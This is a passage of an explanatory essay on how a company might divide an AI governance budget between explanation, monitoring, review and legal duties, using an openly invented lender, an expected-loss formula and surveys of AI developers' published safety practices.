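In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at companies that used explanation methods and found that the main users were engineers debugging their own models. Few of the explanations reached the people affected by the models. The interviews predate the widespread use of chatbots and several laws that now give people a right to an explanation, so this may have changed.

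US lenders were already an exception because they send refusal notices. But the hypothetical lender's data scientist also used its explanation software to trace the faulty credit-bureau feed. Managers who count only the refusal notices will underestimate the software's value.

Companies may need explanations internally just to understand the AI they use. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that in the 2024 Bank of England survey, which covered 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Such a company can hardly explain a decision to a customer, and it may also struggle to decide what to monitor.

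### What AI developers publish about monitoring

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It records whether each developer explicitly described a practice, mentioned it only vaguely or left it out.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
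|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to outsiders who find flaws (bug bounties) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Deliberate attacks to find weaknesses (red teaming) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Ways for employees to escalate concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs in other companies' products | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The comparison covers only public statements, and developers may do more than their frameworks describe. For example, Google DeepMind's entry for output monitoring is vague, although its researchers have published detailed results on the probes that informed the monitoring of Gemini. Some of the ratings are also debatable. Sidhu and colleagues rate xAI's bug bounties as vague in their table but describe them in the text as part of its disclosure programme.

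Even so, the missing reporting channels matter to companies that build on these models. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. If the invented lender's staff notice that the chatbot has started misquoting fees after a model update, they need to be able to report it to someone at the developer. The lender should ask for a named contact before signing a contract, since a public framework may not mention one.

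### Whether companies favour work they can show

Companies may spend too much on explanation and too little on monitoring because the results of explanation are easier to show. A manager can show a customer or regulator a clear explanation, but if the monitoring team catches a fault early, the only visible result may be the team's cost.

The IAPP survey supports part of this account. In it, 61% of respondents said a lack of tangible metrics made it difficult to report on AI governance, the most common answer. But that answer applies to governance as a whole, and explanations are also hard to measure, since the lender can easily count its refusal letters but needs an experiment to learn whether they help anyone.

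In the AI Index figures, far more companies are working on inaccuracy than on explainability, the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly wanted something to show. One likely reason is that some inaccuracies are very visible. Customers complain about a chatbot that invents a fee, and journalists may write about it. A company that mainly wants to avoid complaints and bad press would have little reason to look for errors that go unnoticed, such as when a credit model rejects creditworthy applicants who never find out it was wrong.

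BCG's findings fit a different version of the account, in which paperwork crowds out technical work. A company can quickly write a policy and list the employees who completed training, and both look good in a board report. Testing whether explanations are faithful and checking whether a model still works take longer, and either may reveal problems.

Responsibility teams usually have to convince their own executives and directors, and regulators seem to be a less important audience. When BCG asked who was mainly holding organisations accountable for their use of AI, 87% of respondents named someone internal and only 7.5% named external regulators. Still, 60% of organisations in the AI Index survey said the GDPR had influenced their decisions about responsible AI.

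PwC (2025) reports that nearly 60% of executives in its survey said responsible AI improved returns and efficiency. In the AI Index survey, 30% of respondents credited their policies with greater customer trust and 25% with fewer incidents. The 25% figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 8% of organisations had experienced any AI incident, the same share as a year earlier, so many respondents were probably relying on impressions rather than counting incidents.

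The lender's monitoring team can give its directors better evidence by recording each fault it catches and estimating the harm it prevented. For example, catching the faulty credit-bureau feed after two days would have limited wrongful refusals to about 40 instead of 600, so the team could have reported about 560 avoided. The team should state next to that figure that it assumes the fault would otherwise have lasted a month.

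## How to divide a fixed budget

The lender can use estimates like its 560 avoided refusals to plan next year's work as well as to report on last year's. For example, it could staff its legal duties first, rank its models by materiality, and then give each remaining post to the work that would reduce expected loss the most. This method is an illustration, and all the lender's figures are invented.

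### Legal duties first

A company that considers legal requirements too late can lose a whole system. In Okoone's *Assign direct ownership for AI initiatives*, Seth Dobrin, IBM's former global AI leader, describes an insurance company that spent 18 months building a system, then had to discard it because its legal teams blocked it.

Suppose legal duties take up four of the lender's ten posts. One person produces the reasons for credit refusals, tests them against the model and answers applicants who challenge them. A second checks the credit model's results and keeps its logs. A third oversees the CV-screening tool and informs job applicants about it, and a fourth handles the inventory, complaints and incident reports for all four systems. The number of posts depends on the country. A small US lender, which has no general federal duty to monitor its model, might need only two or three.

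The lender then analyses its most material systems first. The credit and fraud models rank highest because they affect the most money and many people. But this ranking doesn't show whether the next person should work on explanations, monitoring or something else.

### What a failure costs

To compare kinds of work, the lender can estimate how much each model's failures cost in a year:

yearly loss = failures per year × cost per month × (months to notice + months to repair)

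A failure is any fault or change that makes a model's decisions worse, such as a broken data feed. The months to notice run from when the harm starts until someone who can act learns of it, and the months to repair run from then until the harm stops. The formula counts the full cost of every failure that begins in a year, even if it lasts into the next.

Monitoring helps a company notice failures sooner. Diagnosis, including using explanation methods to find the cause, shortens the repair. Readable design and review before launch reduce the number of failures.

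Matt Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, describes how a Google Cloud team that advises customers on keeping their software running arrived at nearly the same formula. The team first sorted risks into a table by likelihood and severity, but most fell into the cell for common and damaging risks, so the table was little help in deciding which to fix first. The team then switched to expected loss, multiplying the time to detect and repair a failure by the number of failures per year and the share of users affected. It measures this loss in minutes of poor service, whereas the lender uses dollars.

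### The fraud model

Suppose the fraud model fails twice a year, and each failure costs $100,000 a month in missed frauds and wrongly blocked customers. Staff take four months to notice each failure and another two to repair it. The yearly loss is 2 × $100,000 × 6, or $1.2 million.

Suppose also that each improvement takes one post. Better monitoring would let staff notice a failure in one month, about as soon as the outcomes arrive, which would halve the loss and save $600,000. Cutting failures to 1.5 a year would save $300,000, and cutting repair to one month would save $200,000. The first post therefore goes to monitoring, which changes the comparison for a second post.

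| Second post on the fraud model (invented) | New yearly loss | Further saving |
|---|---|---|
| Repair in 1 month instead of 2 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 1.5 failures a year instead of 2 | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Notice in half a month instead of 1 | $500,000 | $100,000 |

Monitoring is the best use of the first post but the worst use of the second, because the first person removes most of the delay in detecting failures. Repair then takes up two of the three months that each failure lasts, so the second post should go to diagnosis. If a post costs $150,000 a year, a second person on monitoring would cost more than they saved.

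### The credit model

Suppose the credit model also fails twice a year, loses $100,000 a month during each failure, and takes two months to repair. But staff need 14 months to notice a failure, because they wait 12 months for repayment results and two more to collect and confirm them. The yearly loss is 2 failures × $100,000 a month × 16 months, or $3.2 million.

| First post on the credit model (invented) | New yearly loss | Saving |
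|---|---|---|
| 1.5 failures a year instead of 2 | $2.4 million | $800,000 |
| Notice in 12 months instead of 14 | $2.8 million | $400,000 |
| Repair in 1 month instead of 2 | $3.0 million | $200,000 |

For the credit model, the first post should go to design and review before launch. Preventing a failure saves every month it would have lasted, so preventing one failure in four saves as much time as making every failure a quarter shorter. That is four months per failure for the credit model, compared with two from better monitoring. For the fraud model, prevention saves only one and a half months per failure and better monitoring saves three, so monitoring should come first.

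In general, fewer failures save more than quicker noticing when:

share of failures prevented × months each failure lasts > months saved by noticing sooner

The calculation covers only failures that staff can't see until borrowers default, such as a change in the relation between inputs and defaults. For failures that show up in the inputs within a month, as Bureau A's faulty feed did, the credit model resembles the fraud model, and monitoring is worth more than the table shows.

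### Which assumptions decide the result

For a single model, the ranking of options depends on how long failures last and how much one person can achieve. The number of failures and the monthly cost do not affect this ranking, because both multiply every saving equally, but they matter when the lender compares models.

| Assumption (invented figures) | Saving from fewer failures | Saving from quicker noticing |
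|---|---|---|
| Credit model, as above | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Credit model, each failure costs half as much | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Credit model, review prevents one failure in eight instead of one in four | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Credit model, an early sign allows noticing in 5 months | $800,000 | $1.8 million |
| Fraud model, as above | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Fraud model, staff already notice in 1.5 months | $175,000 | $100,000 |

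The result for the fraud model is fairly secure if staff take four months to notice a failure, because review would then have to prevent more than half of all failures to beat better monitoring. If staff already noticed within six weeks, the first post should go to faster repair rather than review or monitoring, because cutting repair time to one month would save $200,000.

The result for the credit model is much less secure. It depends most on whether missed payments in a loan's first three months reliably predict default. If they do, staff could notice a failure after five months, and monitoring would save more than twice as much as review. Monitoring these early missed payments is the better choice on average if there is more than about a 44% chance that they are a reliable sign. A data scientist can check this against past loans in about a month, for roughly $12,500 in salary. It makes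 sense to do this before committing a whole post to either kind of work.

### The CV-screening tool and the chatbot

The lender has no reliable loss figures for its other two systems, but it can still ask how long their failures last. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low.

As with the credit model, the company using a CV-screening tool never learns how the people it rejects would have performed. In the audit example, a full year of applicants was barely enough to tell a large gap between men and women from chance. Testing the tool before use is therefore worth more than monitoring its results. Board Agenda's *How to avoid an AI failure* (2026) describes a board that approves a recruitment tool on the vendor's assurances and hears six months later that it may be screening out people from particular backgrounds. The board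 then has to explain why it believed the tool was fit to use, which it could do if it had a record of independent tests.

The lender has already bought its tool, so it should test each new version and test again before renewing the contract. Regulators may examine the rankings too. In November 2025, France's equalities regulator found that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements discriminated indirectly by gender, according to IMD's *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution*. The regulator based this on differences in who saw which advertisements, without debating Facebook's intentions.

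The chatbot is closer to the fraud model. A wrong answer appears in the transcript the same day, so staff can notice a failure quickly if they read enough conversations and run the weekly test questions. Review before launch is less useful because the supplier can change the language model afterwards. Repairs can also be quick because the lender can send all questions about fees to an employee while someone finds the cause.

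A single wrong answer usually costs little. An Air Canada passenger won just over CAD$800 in damages and court fees after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares (Alvero and Kouzehkanani, 2025, *The Power of Accountability in AI Governance*). The lender's chatbot gives about 400 seriously wrong answers a month. If one in 100 led to an award of that size, the lender would pay about CAD$3,200 a month, far too little to justify a staff position.

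However, most customers who get a wrong answer never complain and bear the cost themselves. If each of the 400 lost $50, together they would lose $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year. Whether the chatbot justifies a separate post therefore depends on whether the lender counts its customers' losses as well as its own.

### Ten posts

With four posts committed to legal duties, six remain. The first goes to the credit model's design and review, which saves $800,000, and the second to monitoring the fraud model, which saves $600,000. The third goes to noticing credit failures sooner. This now saves $300,000 instead of $400,000, because the first post has already reduced the number of failures. The fourth goes to diagnosing faults in the fraud model and saves $200,000.

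The formula alone would assign the last two posts to repairing the credit model faster, saving $150,000 a year, and improving the fraud model further, saving $100,000. The lender instead gives one to the CV-screening tool and one to the chatbot, based on a judgement about harm to people who don't appear in its accounts. Its managers should record that they gave up about $250,000 a year in estimated savings by making this choice.

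| Work (invented lender) | Posts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for credit refusals | 1 | Legal duty |
| Credit model's results and logs | 1 | Legal duty |
| Oversight of the CV-screening tool | 1 | Legal duty |
| Inventory, complaints and incident reports | 1 | Legal duty |
| Design and review of the credit model | 1 | Saves $800,000 |
| Monitoring of the fraud model | 1 | Saves $600,000 |
| Earlier warning of credit failures | 1 | Saves $300,000 |
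| Diagnosis of faults in the fraud model | 1 | Saves $200,000 |
| Tests of new versions of the CV-screening tool | 1 | Judgement |
| Monitoring of the chatbot | 1 | Judgement |

Four posts are mainly for monitoring and two are mainly for explanation, covering the reasons given for refusals and the diagnosis of faults in the fraud model. The other four cover governance and testing before use. Each post is an amount of working time that more than one person can share. The lender would do better to have two people share the two kinds of explanation work, since they use the same software and one person can cover if the other falls ill.

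Calculating savings separately for each model also undervalues work that benefits several models. If the credit and fraud models both use Bureau A's files, one automatic check on those files could prevent failures in both. The lender should add the savings from both models before comparing the check with other work.

### Asking what happened before asking why

Some practitioners would put diagnosis lower on the list. In CBINEWS's *让AI问责制落地的六种方法* (2026), a Chinese trade article on making AI accountability work, Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI argues that after a failure, people ask why the AI made a decision when they should first ask what the system did. Kale reasons that failures often come from the interaction between a model and the passwords, databases and other software around it, so an explanation of the model alone may miss the cause.

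Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers facing a major outage to preserve the evidence and get the system working as well as possible before looking for the root cause. This matters for the formula because the months to repair end when the harm stops, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

Suppose the lender keeps its previous fraud model ready and can switch to it three days after noticing a failure. The old model misses more fraud and costs $40,000 a month more than a working new one. If the lender has already cut the time to notice a failure to one month, this fallback reduces the yearly loss from $600,000 to about $372,000, a saving of $228,000. A whole post on diagnosis would save $200,000 without the fallback but only $80,000 with it, because quicker diagnosis would then only shorten the time the lender relies on the old model. The lender should therefore set up the fallback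 before it hires someone to speed up diagnosis.

Staff still have to find the cause eventually, or the failure will return when they switch the new model back on. According to Google's guide, engineers troubleshoot more efficiently when they know how a system is supposed to work. A fallback also doesn't correct past decisions. To find the 600 people it had wrongly refused, the lender had to learn that Bureau A's blank fields were the cause.

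A related argument favours monitoring over prevention. The security chief of a healthcare company told Deloitte that trying to prevent every compromise of a computer system would make it very hard to do business, and that the aim should be to detect compromises as quickly as possible and contain them. This is good advice for the fraud model and the chatbot, whose failures staff can see within weeks, but not for a credit model whose failures stay hidden for a year, unless the lender finds an early sign of them.

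### Published risk-based approaches

In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and recommends that companies address the highest risks most urgently. It also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources. The framework doesn't specify how much risk a company should accept or how to choose between two ways of reducing the same risk.

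SR 26-2 likewise calls for more rigorous work on more material models. The Federal Reserve expects a bank's procedures to specify what resources go to managing model risk, but leaves the amounts to the bank. If the lender followed only this guidance, it could reasonably assign two people each to the credit and fraud models, the same split the loss calculation gives. The guidance would give it no basis for starting with review on one model and monitoring on the other.

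NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft that is closer to the calculation. Under the draft, which is open for comment until 7 December, companies would describe each technology risk in terms of money, reputation and their mission, so that executives can compare it with other risks and allocate resources among them. The lender's formula covers only money. If the lender's mission includes fair access to credit, its managers could add a second column for the number of people wrongly refused.

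### Rights are not losses to trade

A critic could object that a right to an explanation is no less important when a data scientist's work would be more profitable elsewhere. The method avoids this problem for legal rights, because the four legal posts are filled first and stay in place whatever the estimated savings from moving them. But companies also owe people some things that no law requires, and allocating the remaining six posts does involve trading those against money.

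*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews this difficulty for the most capable general-purpose models. It notes that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that nobody can quantify, and that other researchers have found violations of fundamental rights hard to express as risks. The difficulty is at least as great for a lender's credit model.

Counting only the lender's own losses leads to a worse division of the budget. Suppose a fault makes the credit model refuse 200 reliable applicants a month. The lender loses $100 of profit on each, or $20,000 a month. The applicants each pay $400 more for a loan elsewhere, or $80,000 a month in total. A lender that ignored the applicants' losses would underestimate the harm by 80% and would probably move staff from the credit model to the fraud model, where more of the losses are its own.

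Including the applicants' losses corrects part of this bias. The lender can also set limits that no saving can override, such as a promise that anyone with an error on file will get a corrected decision within ten days. Similarly, safety engineers must keep reducing a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, even after it meets the minimum standard. Neither measure fully answers the objection, because money can't capture the wrong done to someone whom a model turned down for a job because of their ethnicity. The formula can only show the lender's directors what their decision costs, so they have to decide how much such wrongs matter.

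### Rare disasters

A model can have a low expected loss and still cause a loss that the company would not survive. Suppose the lender turns its chatbot into an agent, and each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will change thousands of customers' accounts in a way that costs $20 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, less than for either of the other two models. If the lender can survive a loss of at most $5 million, expected loss is the wrong measure of this risk.

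Companies can learn little about such risks from experience. Even ten years without a disaster would be statistically compatible with a yearly chance of one as high as 26%. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk managers sometimes rely on experts' estimates when records are this sparse, but that the limits of this approach for advanced AI are underexplored.

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death per plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. No comparable figures exist for a lender's chatbot. The lender can instead limit the size of the loss, which it can do without knowing the probability. It could give the agent permission to change accounts for only 5% of customers at first. If the worst failure happened during this trial and cost the same per customer, the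 loss would be $1 million instead of $20 million.

Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends such gradual releases. Google's engineers had made a change they thought was safe, and it disrupted YouTube for 13 minutes. The paper also recommends a "Big Red Button", a simple way to stop or reverse a dangerous action. If the lender can't reduce the largest possible loss to an amount it would survive, it should not launch the agent. NIST advises companies to stop developing and using a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently. The lender should therefore fund limits on rare disasters along with its legal duties, before it compares savings.

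### The inputs are guesses

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when organisations use them to allocate resources. Matt Brown makes a similar point about Google's version of the formula, whose inputs usually come from intuition and experience. He advises teams to aim for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten, and not to set engineering priorities directly from the resulting list.

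That advice is awkward for the lender, because the savings from its first four posts differ by only a factor of four. If the monthly costs could be wrong by a factor of ten, the lender can't use the formula to show that the credit model should get a post before the fraud model. The formula is more reliable for choosing between kinds of work on the same model, because errors in the monthly cost and the number of failures cancel out. For choices between models, Ziosi and colleagues describe a suitable technique from climate planning. Planners test each option under many plausible futures and prefer one that does reasonably well in most of them. The first post on monitoring the fraud model would pass such a test as long as failures do go unnoticed for months.

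The lender can measure some of the inputs by looking up how long past repairs took and by planting faults in a copy of a system to see how quickly staff notice them. It can't easily measure whether review reduces failures, although the largest saving in the plan depends on this. With two failures a year, it would need more than 40 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5.

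Planting faults is a quicker test here too. Before the next version of the credit model goes to its reviewer, someone else could hide 12 realistic faults in a copy and count how many the reviewer finds. Finding three would support the assumption that review prevents one failure in four, but only weakly, because the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. If the reviewer found none, the lender should consider moving the post to the search for an early sign of default.
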